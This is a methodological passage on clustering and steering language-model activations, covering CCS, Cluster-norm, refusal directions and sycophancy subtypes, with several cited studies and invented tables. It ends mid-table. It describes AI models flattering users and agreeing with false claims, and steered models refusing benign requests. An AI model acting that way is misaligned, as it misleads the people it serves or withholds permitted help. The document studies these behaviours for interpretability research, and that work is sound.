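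The best k also depended on how clusters were matched. On Qwen2.5 7B it was 5 with optimal transport, 7 when each cluster was matched with its nearest neighbour, and 8 when every cluster was matched equally with all the others. If a harmful prompt activated one of a fixed number of mechanisms, one might expect performance to rise until k reached that number and then level off. The results were irregular instead, and they give no reason to interpret 15 or 5 as the number of modes.

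### Reporting a range of values

Before clustering, a researcher should write down the range of k, the selection rule and how to break ties. The range should include k = 1, so the rule must be able to score a single cluster. The report should give the results for every k in the range, including cluster sizes. If the researcher changes the rule after seeing the data, the new choice of k is exploratory and needs a test on situations that were not used to make it.

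It also helps to report which conclusions hold when k changes. Iyer and colleagues found that comments with related emotions, such as fear and nervousness, shared a cluster more often than comments with unrelated ones. This held in all seven models at k = 7, 14, 20, 28 and 35, although it was less consistent with hierarchical clustering and cosine distance. In research on sycophancy, a similar finding might be that flattering a doctor and flattering a friend rarely fall in the same cluster at every k from 2 to 8. That would be a stronger result than a claim of exactly three modes that holds only at k = 3.

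## Checking whether clusters follow behaviour, topic or wording

Stable, well-separated clusters can still reflect something other than the behaviour. An early attempt to identify what language models represent as true shows how easily this happens.

### Clustering true and false answers

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for a model's knowledge in its activations, without using labels or the model's own answers. They wrote each yes-or-no question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", so that one version was true and the other false, and recorded the activation at the last token of each.

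The two versions also end in different words, which could easily hide the effect of truth. To remove the effect of the words, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and the average "No" activation from every "No" activation, separately for each prompt template. (They also rescaled the activations, but found this less important.) They then took the difference within each pair:

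d = [a(Yes) − average a(Yes)] − [a(No) − average a(No)]

Apart from the rescaling, this is the same as centring the ordinary difference vectors. Centring removes any effect of the answer words that is the same in every pair, but the effect of truth remains because its sign varies. If t is the difference between a true and a false version, d contains +t when the correct answer is "Yes" and −t when it is "No". With equal numbers of each, the differences should form two clusters on opposite sides of zero.

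Burns and colleagues call the search for these clusters contrastive representation clustering. One version projects the differences onto their first principal component and splits them at zero, and another looks for a direction along which the differences have two peaks. Averaged over ten datasets and five models, the two versions were 70.1% and 70.2% accurate. The models' own answers were 67.2% accurate after a correction for favouring one answer, and a classifier trained on the correct labels was 83.7% accurate. The method doesn't show which cluster is "true" and which is "false", so the researchers used whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

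Their main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear classifier without labels, rewarding it for giving the two versions probabilities that add up to 1 and are not both near 0.5. CCS reached 71.2% accuracy, and a classifier trained on one dataset often worked on others, even when the answer words were different. Burns and colleagues took these results as evidence that truth is a prominent feature of the activations.

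### Random words and a character's opinion

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, argue that these methods find whichever feature is most prominent, which may not be truth. They first proved that the CCS objective doesn't single out truth. A classifier can get a perfect score using any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal. It does so by giving the "Yes" version a probability of 1 when the property holds and 0 when it doesn't, and the "No" version the opposite. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a classifier, so they also ran experiments.

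They compared CCS, the principal-component method and k-means with k = 2 on the pair differences, running each method with 50 random seeds. The models were T5-11B, a version of it fine-tuned to follow instructions (T5-FLAN-XXL), and Chinchilla 70B.

In the first experiment, the models read film reviews, each followed by a statement that its sentiment was positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompt pairs and "Shed" to the end of the other half. With Chinchilla, k-means and the principal-component method identified sentiment well on the original prompts. On the modified prompts, their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance, and their clusters closely matched the added words. Many of the CCS runs identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

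The effect varied by task and model. When Chinchilla classified texts by topic, k-means and the principal-component method still mostly found the correct answers, and the random words formed a second, less prominent grouping. T5-FLAN-XXL was more resistant to the effect than the other two models.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. Before the answer, each prompt stated the opinion of a character called Alice, for example "Alice thinks it is positive". Her opinion was random, so it carried no information about the review. All three methods tended to predict Alice's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. A single mention of her opinion produced this effect in Chinchilla and T5-11B, but it took several mentions in T5-FLAN-XXL.

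In a third experiment, the prompt gave examples in which Alice avoided the answer "company" because she disliked capitalism, but it never stated her opinion of the text to be classified. With Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answers for texts about companies. K-means and the principal-component method still had high accuracy, although a plot of the activation differences showed four groups, split by the answer and by whether the text was about a company.

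The fourth experiment added no distraction. Farquhar and colleagues used questions designed to invite common misconceptions, and compared a plain template with two others, one that asked for literal, careful answers and one that attributed such answers to a professor. In Chinchilla, the plain template gave lower accuracy, especially for k-means and the principal-component method. The other models showed less consistent differences. Without labels, a researcher could not tell which template to trust.

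### Why the most prominent feature wins

"Banana" affects the clusters even though it appears in both versions of a pair. In the additive decomposition of an activation, subtracting one version from the other cancels the word's average effect but not its interaction with the answer. Changing "negative" to "positive" shifts the activations slightly differently when "Banana" follows than when "Shed" follows.

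Suppose each centred difference contains +t or −t, depending on the correct answer, and +r or −r, depending on the random word, with t and r at right angles. The differences form four groups at the corners of a rectangle. If t has length 1 and r has length 2, splitting the groups by random word leaves an average squared distance of 1 from the centroids, while splitting them by correct answer leaves 4. K-means with k = 2 therefore splits them by random word. The first principal component also lies along r, because the variance is 4 along r and 1 along t.

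Like clusters that follow the answer letter, these two would be stable and well separated but have an ARI of about 0 with the correct answers. Setting k to 4 would recover both distinctions, but the activations alone would not show which distinction was of interest.

Farquhar and colleagues balanced the random words against the correct answers, which let them see which of the two the clusters followed but didn't stop the clusters from following the words. In a real dataset, a distracting feature may be correlated with the behaviour, and a researcher could then mistake one for the other.

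### Removing distractions with Cluster-norm

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, use clustering to remove the distraction before looking for truth. Their method has five steps:

1. Record the activations for both versions of each question.
2. Average the two activations in each pair.
3. Cluster these averages with HDBSCAN.
4. Within each cluster, centre and rescale the "Yes" activations, then do the same separately for the "No" activations.
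5. Subtract the normalised activations within each pair, and apply CCS or the principal-component method.

The second step preserves the effect of truth. Every pair contains one true and one false version, so its average should be the same whichever answer is correct. "Banana" appears in both versions of a pair, so it remains in the average and HDBSCAN can group pairs by it. In the rectangle example, the differences in the "Banana" cluster are r + t and r − t. Their mean is r, and subtracting it leaves only +t and −t.

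The table gives the accuracy on the correct answers for Mistral 7B, with the original normalisation and with Cluster-norm. A classifier trained with labels reached 94% with the random words and 85% with Alice's opinion.

| Distraction | Method | Original | Cluster-norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | Principal component | 51% | 81% |
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% |
| Alice's opinion | Principal component | 68% | 69% |
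| Alice's opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% |

Cluster-norm also helped with random words in five other models, but it barely changed how much accuracy depended on the template. With the principal-component method, accuracy was 66% for the plain template and 79% for the other two, with or without Cluster-norm. Laurito and colleagues explain that the template had changed how the model represented the answer itself, so Cluster-norm had no separate distraction to remove.

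They found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had reported. Alice's stated opinion misled only a few CCS runs in Mistral 7B, and they could not reproduce the experiment with her unstated opinion in any of three models. A distraction's prominence therefore depends on the model, so researchers need to run these checks on the model they are studying.

Cluster-norm would be riskier in a search for behavioural modes. In a persona pair, only one prompt includes an instruction to flatter. If that prompt triggers one of two modes, half of the mode's effect remains in the pair average. HDBSCAN could then cluster the averages by mode, and centring within those clusters would remove the difference the researcher wanted to find.

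### Clusters that follow prompt templates

More recent work has found that clusters can follow different features in different models, even when the prompts are the same. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) clustered circuits rather than activation differences. A circuit is a set of model components and the connections between them that together produce a particular output, and the paper's method traces a separate circuit for each prompt.

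The prompts were sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bottle to", which the model should complete with "Mary". The correct name came first in half of the prompts and second in the other half. The researchers used 15 templates with different wording. They measured the overlap between each pair of circuits with Jaccard similarity, then grouped the circuits using hierarchical clustering with average linkage.

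In GPT-2 Small, the circuits split cleanly into two clusters by the order of the names, with no clear subgroups for wording. In Pythia 160M, they formed more clusters, which were small and followed the wording. A researcher who checked only the 15 wordings in GPT-2 could wrongly conclude that wording had no effect. In mGPT, a multilingual model, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

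Clusters that follow a template aren't necessarily artefacts. In GPT-2, one attention head that copies the correct name received different inputs in the two clusters. When the correct name came second, descriptions of these inputs generated by a language model mentioned the second item in a pair. When it came first, they mentioned more general cues about sentence structure. GPT-2 may therefore solve the task in two ways, depending on the order of the names, though Franco and colleagues call the descriptions suggestive, not conclusive. For behavioural modes too, a match between clusters and templates narrows the possible explanations but doesn't show which is right.

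### Cross-tabulating the clusters

The simplest check is to count how many members of each cluster have each topic, template and answer token. The ARI between the clusters and each set of labels summarises these counts. Prompt length isn't a category, so the researcher can compare its distribution across clusters instead.

Checking one variable at a time can miss a combination. In this invented example, 948 difference vectors come from two templates, and the sycophantic answer is either "A" or "B":

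| Template | Answer token | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | A | 237 | 0 |
| Short | B | 0 | 237 |
| Long | A | 0 | 237 |
| Long | B | 237 | 0 |

Each template appears equally often in every cluster, and so does each answer token, but the template and answer token together predict the cluster perfectly. Similarly, clusters can depend on whether two words in a prompt match, even when neither word predicts the cluster alone. Farquhar and colleagues point out that their clusters may not represent Alice's opinion, because they would look the same if the model only detected whether the answer repeated the word she used.

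With enough variables, some will match the clusters by chance. To allow for this, the researcher can shuffle the cluster labels many times, keeping all rows for a situation together, and record the strongest match in each shuffle.

### Clustering the text alone

Topic and template labels cover only the features the researcher thought of. A broader check is to cluster the prompts themselves, without using the model's activations. The researcher represents each prompt by its word counts or by an embedding from a separate model. They then apply the same algorithm with the same k and compute the ARI between the resulting clusters and the activation clusters. If the persona text is the same in every prompt, only the situation text needs clustering.

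A high ARI between the text clusters and the activation clusters means that the activations add little to a grouping already visible in the text. A low ARI is limited evidence that the activation clusters follow behaviour, because either clustering can follow some other feature. The text clusters may follow topic, the most prominent feature of the text, while the activation clusters follow punctuation.

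The researcher can therefore also train a classifier to predict each activation cluster from simple text features and test it on held-out situations. In the study that compared classifiers for sycophancy, a classifier that used only the words of the responses performed almost as well as one that used activations. However, a model computes its activations from the text, so a sufficiently complex classifier could predict any cluster, including a real mode. Successful prediction is most worrying when it requires only a trivial feature, such as length or a single word. It also helps to check whether the situations form the same groups when the prompt contains no persona, since those groups would not depend on an instruction to flatter.

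### Holding out whole templates

A random split of the situations leaves the same templates in both halves, so clusters that follow a template will pass a test that compares the halves. In the "Banana" experiment, both halves would contain "Banana" and "Shed" prompts, and the clusters would match almost perfectly.

It's better to hold out whole templates. The researcher can centre the differences separately for each template, then repeat the split-half comparison used to test stability, but with different templates in each half. The held-out templates should differ in ways that could matter, such as the answer words, the order of the information or the length. As the GPT-2 result shows, templates that differ only in surface wording may not vary the feature that the clusters follow.

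Passing this test doesn't rule out every other explanation. If every template states the user's opinion just before the answer, clusters based on matching words will transfer between templates just as well as clusters based on deference. For the same reason, the transfer between datasets that Burns and colleagues found is weak evidence about truth.

### Balancing and regressing out

When a check finds a distraction, it is usually best to hold it constant in new prompts. For example, if every answer ends with the same token, the answers can't cluster by final token. If that isn't possible, the researcher can balance the data so that every topic appears equally often in every template. Balancing makes the clusters easier to interpret, but they can still follow the wrong feature, as they did with the random words.

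Without new data, the researcher can regress out a distraction such as topic or length. For a category such as topic, they subtract the topic's average difference vector from each difference vector in that topic. For length, they fit a linear regression that predicts each dimension of the difference vectors from the number of tokens, and keep what the regression doesn't explain. They then cluster what remains. Regressing on topic and length separately doesn't remove effects that depend on the combination of the two.

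Regressing out topic can also remove the behaviour. Suppose two equally common modes lie at +1 and −1 along some direction. The first mode accounts for 90% of the prompts about medicine, and the second for 90% of the prompts about friendship. Topic has no effect of its own. The average is 0.8 for medicine and −0.8 for friendship. After subtracting these averages, most members of the first mode are at 0.2 and most members of the second are at −0.2. The distance between the main groups has fallen from 2 to 0.4, so a little noise would hide it.

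If the clusters disappear after regression, they may have reflected topic alone, or the behaviour may depend on topic. To tell which, the researcher needs prompts that trigger a mode unusual for their topic, such as medical prompts that trigger the second mode. With enough of these, the researcher can also cluster the medical prompts by themselves and check whether the same two groups appear. If all medical prompts trigger one mode and all friendship prompts the other, no adjustment to the existing data can separate topic from mode.

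### Naming the clusters

Researchers usually name a cluster by reading its most typical members or by asking a language model to describe them. A clear name can make a cluster look more distinct than it is.

One experiment used k-means to divide activations from layer 20 of Qwen2.5 7B Instruct into 64 clusters, then split each one in two repeatedly until there were 2,048. A language model judge compared two sets of 20 text excerpts, one from a single cluster and the other a decoy with one excerpt from each of 20 other clusters. The judge picked out the real cluster about 97% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did nearly as well with 64 clusters as with 2,048.

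The clusters were therefore coherent, but not necessarily discrete. Suppose prompts vary evenly along a scale of warmth, and k-means cuts the scale into 21 pieces. Twenty prompts from the middle of one piece will be nearly equally warm, while a decoy set drawn from the other pieces will range from cold to very warm. A judge could easily tell the sets apart even though the scale has no gaps.

The choice of excerpts also helped the judge. With 64 clusters, it was given the 20 excerpts closest to the centroid out of about 161,000, so none came from near the cluster boundaries. It identified features from a sparse autoencoder only 79% of the time, but for a typical feature the 20 excerpts were about half of all those available, so they included many weak examples. Some of the later cluster splits were hard to name. For example, after a cluster of mostly verbs was split in two, "is", "was", "are"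 and "be" appeared in both halves.

Franco and colleagues tested their descriptions of the inputs to attention heads in a similar way. A description passed if a judge accepted it more often for 20 of the strongest examples than for 20 random ones. After a correction for multiple tests, 63% of the descriptions passed for GPT-2 Small, 50% for Pythia 160M and 31% for Gemma 2 2B. They say the test is meant to distinguish a pattern from noise and does not fully measure how good a description is.

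To test the name of a behavioural mode, the researcher can write it using half of the situations, then give a judge only the names and ask it to assign prompts from the other half to clusters. These prompts should include random members and members near the boundary between two clusters, because typical members are the easiest to classify. The judge should also repeat the task with rival names based on topic, length or wording. If "long prompts about medicine" predicts membership as well as "deference to authority", the clusters give no reason to prefer the behavioural name.

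## Testing whether the clusters act differently in the model

A cluster can be stable, well separated and easy to name without affecting what the model does. It would be evidence of a behavioural mode if cluster membership predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts, and if changing the activations along the cluster's direction had an effect that equally large changes in other directions did not have.

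### Predicting behaviour on new prompts

To test whether the clusters predict behaviour, the researcher assigns each difference vector from a new situation to the nearest existing centroid and has the model reply to each prompt several times. A judge who can't see the cluster assignments then scores every reply for a few behaviours chosen in advance, such as agreeing with the user, praising them or leaving out a concern.

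A difference between clusters may come entirely from topic. Suppose the model leaves out the concern for 75% of the prompts in cluster 1 but only 35% in cluster 2. In this invented breakdown, cluster membership adds nothing once the topic is known:

| Topic | Cluster 1 | Cluster 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 80% of 180 prompts | 80% of 20 prompts |
| Friendship | 30% of 20 prompts | 30% of 180 prompts |

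The researcher can control for several such variables at once by fitting two regressions. One predicts the behaviour from topic, template, prompt length and the vector's position along the mean direction, and the other adds the cluster. If adding the cluster doesn't improve predictions of the behaviour in held-out situations, the clusters add no useful information about it. Both regressions include the position along the mean direction because clusters that differ only in strength could otherwise pass this test.

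Even a good prediction doesn't show that the model uses the difference between clusters when it writes a reply. Testing that requires an intervention.

### The steering matrix

The usual intervention is to steer the model with each cluster's centroid and measure several behaviours each time. The results form a matrix with one row per centroid and one column per behaviour, where each entry is the change in how often the behaviour occurs compared with the unsteered model. If the clusters are behavioural modes, steering with each centroid should mainly change the behaviour that distinguishes its cluster.

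*Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* uses a standard of evidence from cognitive science called double dissociation, in which one intervention changes behaviour A but not B, and another changes B but not A. The study compared factual sycophancy, in which a model accepts a false claim it had earlier corrected, with opinion sycophancy, in which it drops a neutral position to endorse the user's view. The table shows how much each steering vector could change the rate of each type in Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

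| Steering vector | Factual sycophancy | Opinion sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 22 | 19 |
| Opinion | 11 | 59 |

Each behaviour responded most to its own vector, but the factual vector changed opinion sycophancy almost as much as factual sycophancy, so the two subtypes were only partly separate. They were nearly the same in Gemma 3 12B, where the two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.84 and each vector changed both sycophancy rates by 63 to 82 points. How separate two subtypes are can therefore depend on the model.

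When the rows are cluster centroids, they may look alike because each centroid is the overall mean of the difference vectors plus the cluster's deviation from it, so steering with any centroid also produces the effect of the overall mean. Steering with the deviation alone tests the contrast between clusters more directly. With two clusters of equal size, the deviations are exact opposites, so adding one is the same as subtracting the other.

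### What to compare the centroids with

Large changes to the activations can alter behaviour whatever their direction, so the matrix needs control rows, with every vector scaled to the same length. These invented results, in percentage points, include three kinds:

| Direction | Agreement | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1 | +30 | +8 |
| Cluster 2 | +9 | +28 |
| Overall mean | +24 | +22 |
| Centroids from shuffled assignments | +24 | +21 |
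| Random directions | +1 | 0 |

Random directions are the easiest control to beat. In thousands of dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to anything the model represents, so almost any direction related to sycophancy will have a larger effect. Random weighted sums of the centred difference vectors are harder to beat because they lie along directions in which the data vary.

For the shuffled control, the researcher randomly assigns situations to clusters of the same sizes as the originals and recomputes the centroids. If 948 vectors have a typical cosine of 0.5 with their mean, the centroid of a random half will have a cosine above 0.99 with that mean. Shuffled centroids therefore behave much like the overall mean, and in the table they raise both behaviours. The evidence for modes is that, compared with the overall mean, cluster 1's centroid raises agreement more and praise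 much less, while cluster 2's does the opposite.

The researcher can summarise this pattern in one number by subtracting each cluster's effect on the other behaviour from its effect on its own, then adding the two differences. This gives (30 − 8) + (28 − 9) = 41, and the researcher can compare it with the results of the same calculation for 99 or more shuffles.

Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, used a random member of the same cluster as another control. They sampled 500 answers to each question from Qwen3 8B and clustered the answers by their meaning and by which internal features of the prompt made them more likely. To steer towards a cluster, they took its medoid, the most representative answer, and scaled the 5 or 10 features that mattered most to it. They measured how the model's preference for answers in the cluster changed.

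The rank correlation between steering strength and this change was 0.20 to 0.35 for the medoids, 0.10 to 0.22 for random members, and close to zero for medoids of clusters based on meaning alone. The medoid therefore represented its cluster better than a random member, although the correlations are modest. Cho and colleagues chose features that they had estimated to influence the medoid answer, which partly explains the effect on the medoid itself. The effect on other answers is therefore more informative. In one example, strengthening the medoid's features raised the average score of held-out answers by 0.60, compared with 0.07 for a random member's features.

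### Sufficiency and necessity

A direction is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it makes the model show the behaviour on prompts where it otherwise wouldn't. It is necessary if the model doesn't show the behaviour without it. Researchers usually test necessity by removing the direction from the activations. Both properties are matters of degree and depend on the model, layer and prompts.

A direction can be sufficient for a behaviour without being necessary. If a model has one direction for pleasing people and another for avoiding conflict, and either can lead to flattery, adding one may produce flattery, but removing it leaves the other. A direction can also be necessary without being sufficient. Agreeing with a user's opinion may require a direction that represents "the user has stated an opinion", but adding that direction when the user has only asked about the weather doesn't supply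 an opinion to agree with.

If a cluster's direction is sufficient to produce a behaviour, that alone is weak evidence of a separate mode, because the overall mean direction may produce it too. A claim about separate modes needs directions that produce different behaviours.

### Eleven refusal directions

The refusal study by Joad and colleagues is a useful test of that claim because its directions looked quite different but had similar effects. The study used 11 sets of prompts from four benchmarks. Some prompts asked for hate speech or help with crimes, and others were incomplete, asked for something the model couldn't do, or treated it as a person. To get a direction for each set, Joad and colleagues averaged the activations for 32 prompts that the model should decline and subtracted the average for 32 benign prompts. Most of the analysis uses activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at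 a token just before the reply.

They describe typical cosine similarities between the directions as 0.4 to 0.6. The full table has a wider spread, from −0.06 to 0.92. Of the 55 pairs, 18 are between 0.4 and 0.6, 26 are higher and 11 are lower, with a median of 0.57. Sampling noise doesn't explain these differences, since directions from repeated samples of one category had average cosines of at least 0.96. (That figure is somewhat flattering for small categories. There were only 50 prompts about hate speech, so any two samples of 32 shared at least 14.)

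Hierarchical clustering of the directions with cosine distance gave two groups. One contained seven directions related to safety and content policy, and the other contained the four directions for requests that were incomplete, indeterminate, unsupported or humanising. The silhouette score was higher for two groups than for three, four or five, but the search didn't consider a single group. Average and complete linkage produced the same two groups.

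### The effect of a shared benign pool

Ten of the eleven sets drew their benign prompts from the same pool. As with difference vectors that share a baseline, this alone can produce a cosine of 0.5. It does so when the average activations for two refusal categories and for the benign prompts are all the same distance apart, even though the two kinds of refusal are then no closer to each other than to the benign prompts.

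Higher cosines are stronger evidence of similarity. The directions for hate speech and help with crimes had a cosine of 0.92. If the two vectors were equally long, the categories were only about 40% as far from each other as from the benign prompts.

Because all ten directions share the same pool of benign prompts, anything unusual about those prompts also affects every direction. If the prompts were unusually short, for example, every direction would include an effect of length, which would tend to raise the cosines. Repeated samples agree closely, which suggests that random noise in the benign average matters less than such systematic differences.

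The choice of benign prompts can also affect the clusters. Changing the shared benign average shifts all ten directions by the same vector. Like centring, this changes their cosines and could therefore change the tree. Repeating the analysis with several benign sets matched to the refusal prompts in topic, length and style would test this.

### The same trade-off at different speeds

Joad and colleagues steered the model on 100 prompts it should refuse and 100 it should answer. They chose the prompts so that the unsteered model handled half of each group correctly. At the strength they used for their main results, each of the 11 directions made Gemma refuse 92% to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93% to 100% of the benign ones. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except with the direction for incomplete requests, which left both refusal rates near 50% in Qwen.

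When a model refuses almost everything, the rates have little room to differ. A separate set of results for Gemma at several strengths is more informative:

| Strength | Safety directions: harmful refused | Safety directions: benign refused | Other directions: harmful refused | Other directions: benign refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97% | 21–29% | 89–95% | 20–24% |
| 30 | 95–99% | 56–82% | 91–96% | 38–40% |
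| 60 | 99–100% | 96–100% | 94–100% | 47–71% |
| 100 | 100% | 98–100% | 98–100% | 88–97% |

At strength 30, the two groups had clearly different effects on benign prompts, even though every vector had the same length. But the directions appear to produce much the same trade-off between refusing harmful prompts and refusing benign ones, with some needing a higher strength to reach the same point. The direction for help with crimes reached 98% refusal of harmful prompts and 66% refusal of benign ones at strength 30, while the direction for humanising requests reached 100% and 66% at strength 60.

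Comparisons between directions are safer than comparisons with the unsteered model. At strength 10, Gemma refused 20% to 29% of the benign prompts, compared with the 50% reported without steering. Adding a refusal direction shouldn't lower that rate, and the paper doesn't explain why it did.

### How the model refuses

Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions affect how the model refuses more than whether it refuses. For example, they asked the model how to steal money from an old lady. With the direction for humanising requests, the model replied that it was an AI and couldn't steal. With the direction for incomplete requests, it replied that it didn't understand.

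A language model judge classified 25 steered replies per direction by the reason they gave. In Gemma, the humanising and unsupported directions led to refusals that all cited the model's limitations, while the seven safety directions led mainly to refusals that cited safety. The pattern was weaker in the other models. In Llama, safety was the most common reason under the humanising direction, given in 48% of replies.

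Topic could explain some of this, so Joad and colleagues rewrote the prompts behind some directions, keeping the topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rewrote safety prompts as requests beyond the model's abilities, the rebuilt direction raised refusals citing those limits from 6 of 50 without steering to 26 of 50. Three rewrites towards safety raised safety refusals less, from 26 of 50 without steering to between 30 and 33, and two other rewrites failed. Comparing the rebuilt directions with the original ones, rather than with the unsteered model, would have better isolated the effect of rewriting.

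### A shared core of refusal features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for a source of the similar effects. For each category, they ranked the autoencoder's features by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on benign prompts the model answered. Steering with the top ten features made Gemma refuse both harmful and benign prompts more often, while steering with random sets of features had much weaker and less regular effects.

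They also compared the top 1,000 of 16,384 features for each category. At each of three layers, 878 to 893 features appeared on all eleven lists. They interpret these as a shared core of refusal, with a smaller number of specialised features supplementing it. For example, some specialised features were most active on requests to transcribe audio, and others on requests for exact predictions of the future.

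The size of this core is uncertain. Sparse autoencoders activate few features at a time, so many features may never be active on either set of prompts and would score zero. If fewer than 1,000 features had positive scores, features tied at zero would fill the rest of each list, and software that breaks ties in a fixed order could put the same ones on every list. The shared benign pool could also increase the overlap. Ties don't affect the steering results with ten features, but those results show a common effect, not how many features the categories share.

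### Separating agreement from praise

Steering had more selective effects in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025), which compared three behaviours: agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a correct claim, and praising the user. In one example, the user states that 18 − 12 = 5. A model that agrees is sycophantic, whether or not it also praises the user.

Vennemeyer and colleagues defined the behaviours in advance rather than finding them by clustering, but their steering matrix would work equally well for clusters. They used nine datasets of arithmetic and simple facts, and independently varied whether the claim was correct and whether praise was present. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in at least 80% of 50 samples and with a clear preference for the right answer, so they didn't mistake ignorance for sycophancy.

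The direction for each behaviour is the average activation at the end of responses that show it, minus the average at the end of responses that don't. In Qwen3 30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement had a cosine of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10, but only 0.07 at layer 25. The praise direction stayed nearly at right angles to both.

They then steered three models with each direction. The table gives the change in the target behaviour, in percentage points averaged across layers. The brackets give the largest change in any other behaviour, averaged the same way.

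| Steered behaviour | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with false claims | 16.6 (1.0) | 10.4 (1.5) | 7.1 (0.6) |
| Agreement with correct claims | 8.7 (0.4) | 4.1 (0.2) | 7.6 (2.2) |
| Praise | 9.3 (0.4) | 3.9 (0.0) | 38.8 (7.9) |

The averages include layers where steering did little. Vennemeyer and colleagues call a layer selective if steering changes the target behaviour by at least 3 points and at least three times as much as any other behaviour. (Changes below 1 point in other behaviours count as 1 point.) Between 11% and 63% of layers were selective, depending on the model and behaviour.

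The results for praise are fairly convincing, but those for agreement are weaker than they look. Without steering, the models' agreement was already at its maximum for correct claims and near zero for false ones. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore added the direction for agreeing with false claims and subtracted the one for agreeing with correct claims. A single general direction for agreement could produce both results, because adding it would mainly raise agreement with false claims and subtracting it would mainly lower agreement with correct ones.

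A test on 2,451 harder questions avoids much of this problem. Before steering, 49.8% of Qwen3 30B's responses agreed with false claims and 6.2% agreed with correct ones. Subtracting the direction for false claims lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 percentage points and with correct claims by 0.2. Adding the direction for correct claims raised agreement with correct claims by 2.9 points and with false claims by 0.9. These effects are small but fairly selective, which is consistent with the difference between the two directions at layer 25.

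A third test used conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false belief. Adding the direction for false claims made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier on average, compared with 0.02 for the other agreement direction. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10.

Whether the directions seem distinct depends partly on which behaviours a researcher measures. Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise and agreement separately, while Joad and colleagues' main measure counted all refusals together. If the refusal matrix had separate columns for refusals based on safety, inability and missing information, some of the directions in Gemma would look much more distinct. Similarly, a single score for sycophancy could hide the difference between praise and agreement.

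### What a null result means

If every direction has the same effect, the clusters may not be modes, but there are other possible explanations, such as redundancy. Suppose a model flatters whenever either of two mechanisms is active. If both are active on most prompts, removing one changes little because the other is enough. Joad and colleagues cite related work on refusal features that stay inactive until a researcher suppresses earlier ones. To test for redundancy, a researcher can remove both mechanisms together and check whether the combined effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

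A model might also use separate mechanisms to detect harmful and incomplete requests, but the same later mechanism to decline both. Steering at or after that later step would hide the earlier difference, so it's worth repeating the matrix at several layers.

Steering can also push activations outside their normal range. If prompts normally vary by 5 units along a direction and the researcher adds 100, later layers receive values that rarely or never occurred in training. The model may then repeat itself or give a stock reply, whichever direction was added. One of the steered refusals printed by Joad and colleagues repeats nearly the same sentence three times. Vennemeyer and colleagues' formula adds four times the average difference between examples with and without the behaviour, and 32 times on the harder questions. These are large changes if the vectors kept their original length.

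Large changes can create false differences too, since one direction may disrupt the model sooner than another. A researcher can project ordinary activations onto each direction, note their range and choose strengths that keep the changed activations mostly inside it. This checks only one direction at a time, so an activation could still be an unusual combination of ordinary values. Measuring whether the replies remain coherent also helps. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* used a related safeguard, limiting how many replies could be neither clearly sycophantic nor clearly not.

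A small test may also miss a real difference. With 100 independent prompts and a rate near 50%, the standard error of each rate is 5 percentage points, so the test may not give clear evidence of a 10-point difference between two directions. To claim that directions have the same effect, a researcher should state in advance how large a difference would still be negligible and show that the confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. The claim then applies only to the layers, strengths and behaviours tested.

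## A worked assessment: three kinds of sycophancy in Gemma 2

Jain and colleagues set out to show that sycophancy in Gemma 2 9B is three behaviours rather than one. In *Gotta Catch them all*, their k-means clusters match three sycophantic personas perfectly. Whether this is evidence of three behavioural modes depends on how they built the data.

### Three personas with one wording each

They had GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, write 948 situations in which someone is under pressure to agree. The situations combine eight settings, such as work or healthcare, with eight kinds of pressure, such as flattery or the threat of conflict. Gemma read each one under a neutral persona and three sycophantic ones:

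- The warm persona values harmony and softens its position when others seem upset.
- The ingratiating persona agrees when it has something to gain, such as approval or opportunity.
- The conflict-avoidant persona yields because it fears backlash.

This gave 3,792 prompts. Jain and colleagues recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt at layers 14, 18, 22, 26, 30 and 34 of the model's 42. For each situation, they subtracted the neutral activation from each of the other three.

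This is the design with known conditions. Each persona has only one wording, so the constant part of its activation differences reflects everything that distinguishes its text from the neutral persona's, including length. The sycophantic personas are 83 to 94 words long, and the neutral one is 30.

Jain and colleagues also report that the main directions of the three sets of differences nearly coincide and account for about 40% of their variance. They interpret this as a shared sycophancy axis, but a longer persona text and a shared baseline would both help to produce such an axis. They wrote an anti-sycophantic persona of about 70 words, but recorded activations only for the other four personas. Subtracting the neutral activations from those for the anti-sycophantic persona would show how much of the axis is unrelated to sycophancy.

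The prompts also ask the model to role-play, reacting as the person described would. In the example of the doctor and his patient, it speaks as Sarah. Its replies show how it writes a sycophantic character, which may differ from how it flatters its own users.

### The clustering results

Jain and colleagues ran three clustering methods at two layers and compared the clusters with the persona labels. The table gives the adjusted Rand index (ARI).

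| Personas | Layer | k-means | Spectral | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
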